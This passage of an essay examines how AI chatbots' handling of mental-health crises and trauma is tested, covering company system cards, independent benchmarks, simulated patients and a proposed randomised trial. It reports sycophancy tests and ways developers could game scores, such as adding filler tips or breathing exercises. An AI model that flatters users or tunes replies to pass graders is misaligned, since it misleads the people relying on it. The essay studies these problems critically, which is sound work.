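Such grading can miss how a reply affects the user. In one example that OpenAI presents as an improvement, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. The model says firmly that nothing can do this, gives steps for calming down and suggests people to contact. It ends by asking which part "feels the most frightening" right now. That question may be harmless, or it may undo some of the calming. OpenAI's published results don't show which, because they describe the quality of replies and not how users felt after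 reading them.

Anthropic published similar tests in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, it replied appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The longer tests check, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions, so asking them can raise a model's score.

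In a harder test, Anthropic had Claude take over partway through real conversations about mental health or self-harm that users had shared, including some that older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. This is the most relevant of Anthropic's tests, because a chatbot that has already asked three questions about a crash also needs to be able to change direction.

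Anthropic ran a version of this test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. The company attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back, and says Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. But the company didn't specifically choose conversations with bad earlier replies, so it's unclear how many conversations needed correcting.

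Newer system cards, in which companies report a model's test results, rely more on simulated users. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an AI model played users who adapted to each reply and tried to draw out bad ones, and the company graded every message from the chatbot instead of only the last. GPT-5.6 Sol's messages were acceptable 98.1% of the time on mental health, 96.1% on emotional reliance and 90.1% on self-harm, down from its predecessor's 96.7% on self-harm. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model online, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. If simulated users can mislead a company about how its own model behaves, they are even less reliable for predicting how real users will fare.

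The same system card introduced tests for users under 18. They cover self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, gore, sexual content, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, but not questions about painful experiences. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra kept to its limits for teenagers more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI counts a reply as a success if it doesn't break the company's policies, as it did in its 2025 tests. A sympathetic question about a crash presumably breaks none of them, so a chatbot could ask ten in a row and have every one counted as a success.

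Companies also report scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed marking criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects the 610 conversations about mental health and compares 20 models on them. These separate scores are easier to interpret, but they still measure only the quality of the models' replies.

### Independent tests

In some independent tests, a model can raise its score by asking more questions. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on the same 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. 160 of the patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Most models scored close to the maximum for supportive conversation. They differed mainly in "risk exploration", or whether they asked enough to understand the danger, with scores from 22 to 93 out of 100.

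That emphasis is right for someone who may be suicidal or whose partner is violent, but a developer who trains for a high score could end up with a model that questions everybody. Counting the needless questions put to the 40 patients who were not at risk would be a good way to check for this. Vowels and colleagues say they measured whether conversations fitted the rubric (their list of marking criteria), not whether anyone's symptoms changed.

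Testers don't all agree that a model deserves credit for inviting more conversation. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes six models' replies to people in crisis and leaves open whether it is better for a model to keep the person talking or to stop and direct them to a human who can help.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test focused on teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could see how much the teenager's behaviour mattered.

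Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria, and 24.9% when a system prompt said that the user was a teenager and explained how to keep the user safe. The prompt helped little with indirect signs of suicide risk, where the failure rate stayed at 52%. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a separate test that used 300 role plays designed by clinicians.

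None of the 22 criteria in SAFE-Teen concerns pressing someone for traumatic detail. This omission matters in one of the published transcripts, where a simulated 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asks if this is PTSD. Claude Sonnet 5.5 asks whether the nightmares replay what happened. Later it asks what the teenager remembers from the dreams, "if you're okay sharing", and then asks several times about other symptoms. The teenager complains about having to "answer more stuff". Claude apologises and stops asking, and in its next reply says that PTSD is likely.

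Mock and colleagues list the diagnosis as the failure. It may well have been the worst mistake, and Claude did make it easy to decline the question about the dreams. But a chatbot that asked about the dreams ten times without offering a diagnosis would have passed that criterion. The clinicians who helped design the test struggled to agree on when checking for risk turns into raising new worries unnecessarily.

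### What simulated patients leave out

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, the February 2026 study that found co-rumination in its worst conversations, tried to measure the chatbots' effects on patients as well as assess their replies. Its 15 simulated patients had alcohol problems and were scheduled for four weekly sessions with each chatbot. An AI model played each patient and rated the patient's state from 1 to 5 on ten measures, such as hopelessness and craving. It updated the ratings after every chatbot message and gave a reason. Between sessions, it wrote a diary of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt.

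This is a clever way to look for harm that builds up slowly. Nine clinicians and students who reviewed some of the sessions rated the patients' realism 3.77 out of 5 on average. But readers should be cautious, because patients who read a US government booklet about drinking instead of talking to a chatbot had 489 adverse outcomes, compared with 217 to 362 for the four ordinary chatbots. Their recovery scores also fell as they read.

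A booklet is unlikely to have done that much damage. More likely, the AI model wrote gloomier weeks for patients who had nobody to talk to. This kind of simulation can show that recounting a trauma slows recovery only if the model playing the patient already behaves as though it does. Real people also tend to recover after a trauma without help, but a simulated patient will do so only if the model writes it that way.

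Counting bad events can mislead too. The study recorded fewer self-harm crises with a deliberately cruel chatbot than with the others. The researchers think this was because its patients quit before they could mention any.

### Scoring whole conversations

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that testers should grade how a conversation develops, not just individual replies. They worry mainly about delusions and suicide, where a chatbot may reinforce a belief a little more with each message until the user is in danger. They want testers to report when warning signs first appear, how these build up and whether the chatbot keeps trying to help. Short tests also need checking against much longer conversations, because harmful ones can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks.

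The argument applies at least as well to questions about trauma, since the fifth question may matter more than the first. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated 8,640 conversations based on real cases of harm, and an AI grader judged that 37% of the replies it rated made further harm more likely. But the grader rated each exchange without the conversation before it, so it couldn't have distinguished a first question from a fifth.

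Morrin and colleagues say that even a record of the whole conversation isn't enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. They suggest asking people afterwards how agitated they are and how much they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept. These measures would be a clear improvement on grades alone, but they wouldn't replace months of follow-up.

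### Four measures that fit the question

Testers could get closer to the case of the woman and her email by simulating users who mention a recent painful event while asking for something else. They would also need to simulate users who clearly want to talk about the event, so that a model can't do well just by avoiding the subject.

The most direct measure is how often the chatbot asks for traumatic detail unprompted. A question would count if it asked what the user saw, heard, thought or felt during the event, unless the user had asked to talk about it or the task required it. For example, "What do you remember most?" would count, but "Are you hurt?" wouldn't. The score would be the share of conversations with at least one such question. A developer could improve the score without changing much by turning questions into statements, because "You must have seen the car coming" brings back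 the same memory. Graders should also count guesses about what the user went through. They should deduct marks for ignoring the crash or failing to ask about injuries, because otherwise the model that showed the least concern would get the best score.

A single question may do no harm, so graders also need to measure repetition. They could record the longest run of replies that go back over the same event or feeling without adding information, a new perspective or something to do. SAFE-Teen's method of copying conversations would work well here. Testers could copy a conversation at the chatbot's first question, continue one copy with a user who answers at length and the other with a user who would rather not say, and check whether the chatbot asks the second user fewer questions. If developers knew that five repetitive replies in a row counted as a failure, they could train a model to insert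 a breathing exercise after the fourth. Reporting the full range of results instead of a pass mark would make that trick less useful.

Automated graders may miss repetition. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks whole conversations for four kinds of chatbot fault. One kind is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks, and the system caught only 68% of the conversations that contained them, so human graders would have to check a sample.

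Another measure is the share of the conversation the chatbot devotes to distress versus next steps. Graders could label each reply by its main purpose and compare the first half of the conversation with the second. Someone whose mother died yesterday may want to talk about her all evening and need no plan, so no particular share is correct, and the measure is better suited to comparing models than to passing or failing them. It is also easy to game by adding a generic tip to every reply, so graders could count only the steps that fit the user's situation. OpenAI has a similar problem with HealthBench, where longer answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria, and adjusts its scores for length.

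How a conversation ends is harder to test, because a simulation that stops after a fixed number of messages has no natural ending. Testers would have to let simulated users leave once they had what they came for. Graders could then record whether the chatbot finished the task and whether its last message asked for more. Morrin and colleagues warn against abrupt endings, since patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse. That doesn't prove that a chatbot does harm by refusing to continue. A developer could game this test by making the chatbot say goodbye every few messages. Real conversations, shared with consent, would help expose this, because users cut off too soon would often come straight back.

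The invented conversation in which the woman ends up saying she ruins everything would do badly on all four measures. Two of the chatbot's three replies ask for details of the crash that she hadn't offered, only the first gives her anything she can use, and the last asks when else she has felt this way. A grader who saw the replies one at a time might well pass all three, because each sounds kind.

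Developers can game any of these measures more easily if they know the test conversations, so Vowels and colleagues keep theirs private, along with their scoring examples. As a result, outsiders can't fully check what earns a high score. Publishing all the scoring rules while keeping the conversations secret would be a reasonable compromise.

### A trial of asking against acknowledging

These measures would show how often chatbots press people for detail, but only an experiment with real people can show whether this harms them. Morrin and colleagues call for supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, and the debriefing trials suggest how to design one for this question.

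The participants would be adults who had been in an accident or assaulted in the past two weeks, recruited through hospitals, for example. Each would get a chatbot for a month to help with practical matters such as insurance, time off work and appointments. After a short questionnaire about their symptoms, a computer would randomly assign them to one of two versions of the chatbot, balancing the groups for injuries and early symptoms. Unlike in the burns trial, recruiters wouldn't be able to see the next assignment.

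Both versions would express sympathy, ask about immediate danger, do the task and give the same information about common reactions. The acknowledging version would then offer once to talk about what happened. The asking version would instead ask up to three questions per conversation about what the person remembered, thought and felt. Both would listen if someone chose to talk, but only the asking version would seek more detail.

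The researchers would measure PTSD symptoms at 1, 6 and 12 months. Each time, interviewers who didn't know which version people had used would also assess them for PTSD. The main result should be the symptom score at 6 months, because most natural recovery is over by then. The 1-month results would show whether any harm appeared early, and the 12-month results whether it persisted. The researchers should also ask about depression, sleep and how often people had talked to friends and family. They would need to follow up with people who stopped using the chatbot, since more people dropped out of the debriefing groups than the control groups in the early trials.

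Some people will object to asking questions that might do harm. But chatbots already ask them with nobody checking on the users afterwards, and it's quite possible that the questions are harmless or even help. The trial would still need safeguards:

- Researchers would tell people beforehand that the chatbot might bring up the event, and that they could skip any question or leave the study.
- The chatbot would stop asking as soon as someone declined.
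- A clinician would be on call, and anyone in immediate danger of suicide would get help at once instead of joining the trial.
- An independent committee would review the results as they came in, and could stop the trial if there was strong evidence of harm.
- Anyone with PTSD at a follow-up would be offered treatment.

Two of these safeguards would make harm harder to detect. The warning prepares people for questions that would normally come as a surprise, and treatment after the first follow-up would shrink any difference between the groups at six and 12 months. Both safeguards are still worth including, but the researchers should record who gets treatment and compare the groups on that too.

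### How many people it would take

The size of the trial depends mostly on how small a harm it needs to detect. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For symptom scores, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD² ≈ 15.7 / SMD²

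The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the SMD is squared, halving the harm to be detected quadruples the number of people. For a difference in the percentage with PTSD, such as 13% against 10%, the calculation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

| Harm to detect | People per group | Total to recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
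| SMD of 0.26, the Cochrane estimate for debriefing at 6 to 13 months | 232 | 580 |
| SMD of 0.11, the Cochrane estimate at 1 to 4 months | 1,300 | 3,240 |
| PTSD in 13% instead of 10% | 1,770 | 4,430 |

The smallest trial would probably be too small. The estimate of 0.26 came mostly from the burns trial, and three questions from a chatbot are a much weaker intervention than a full debriefing. Many people would also ignore the questions. If half did, and the questions harmed the rest by 0.26 on average, the difference between the groups would be only 0.13, and the trial would need about 930 people per group.

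Testing whether the most distressed people fare worst would take more participants. If they make up a quarter of each group, as in the Oxford follow-up, detecting a harm of 0.26 among them would again take about 930 people per group, 232 of them highly distressed. Showing that they were harmed by 0.26 more than everyone else would take about 1,240 per group.

The largest version of the trial, with 1,770 people per group, is worth considering because so many people use chatbots. If a million people a year mentioned a recent trauma to a chatbot that asked for details, a rise in PTSD from 10% to 13% would mean 30,000 more people with the disorder. The trial would also be informative if 10% of each group had PTSD, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +2 percentage points, which would rule out a three-point increase.

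Recruiting 4,430 people soon after a trauma would be difficult, but a large AI company could help. The 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, run with OpenAI, enrolled 2,539 people but lost many because they missed daily tasks or surveys. A trial with three follow-ups in a year that let people use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked might keep more participants.
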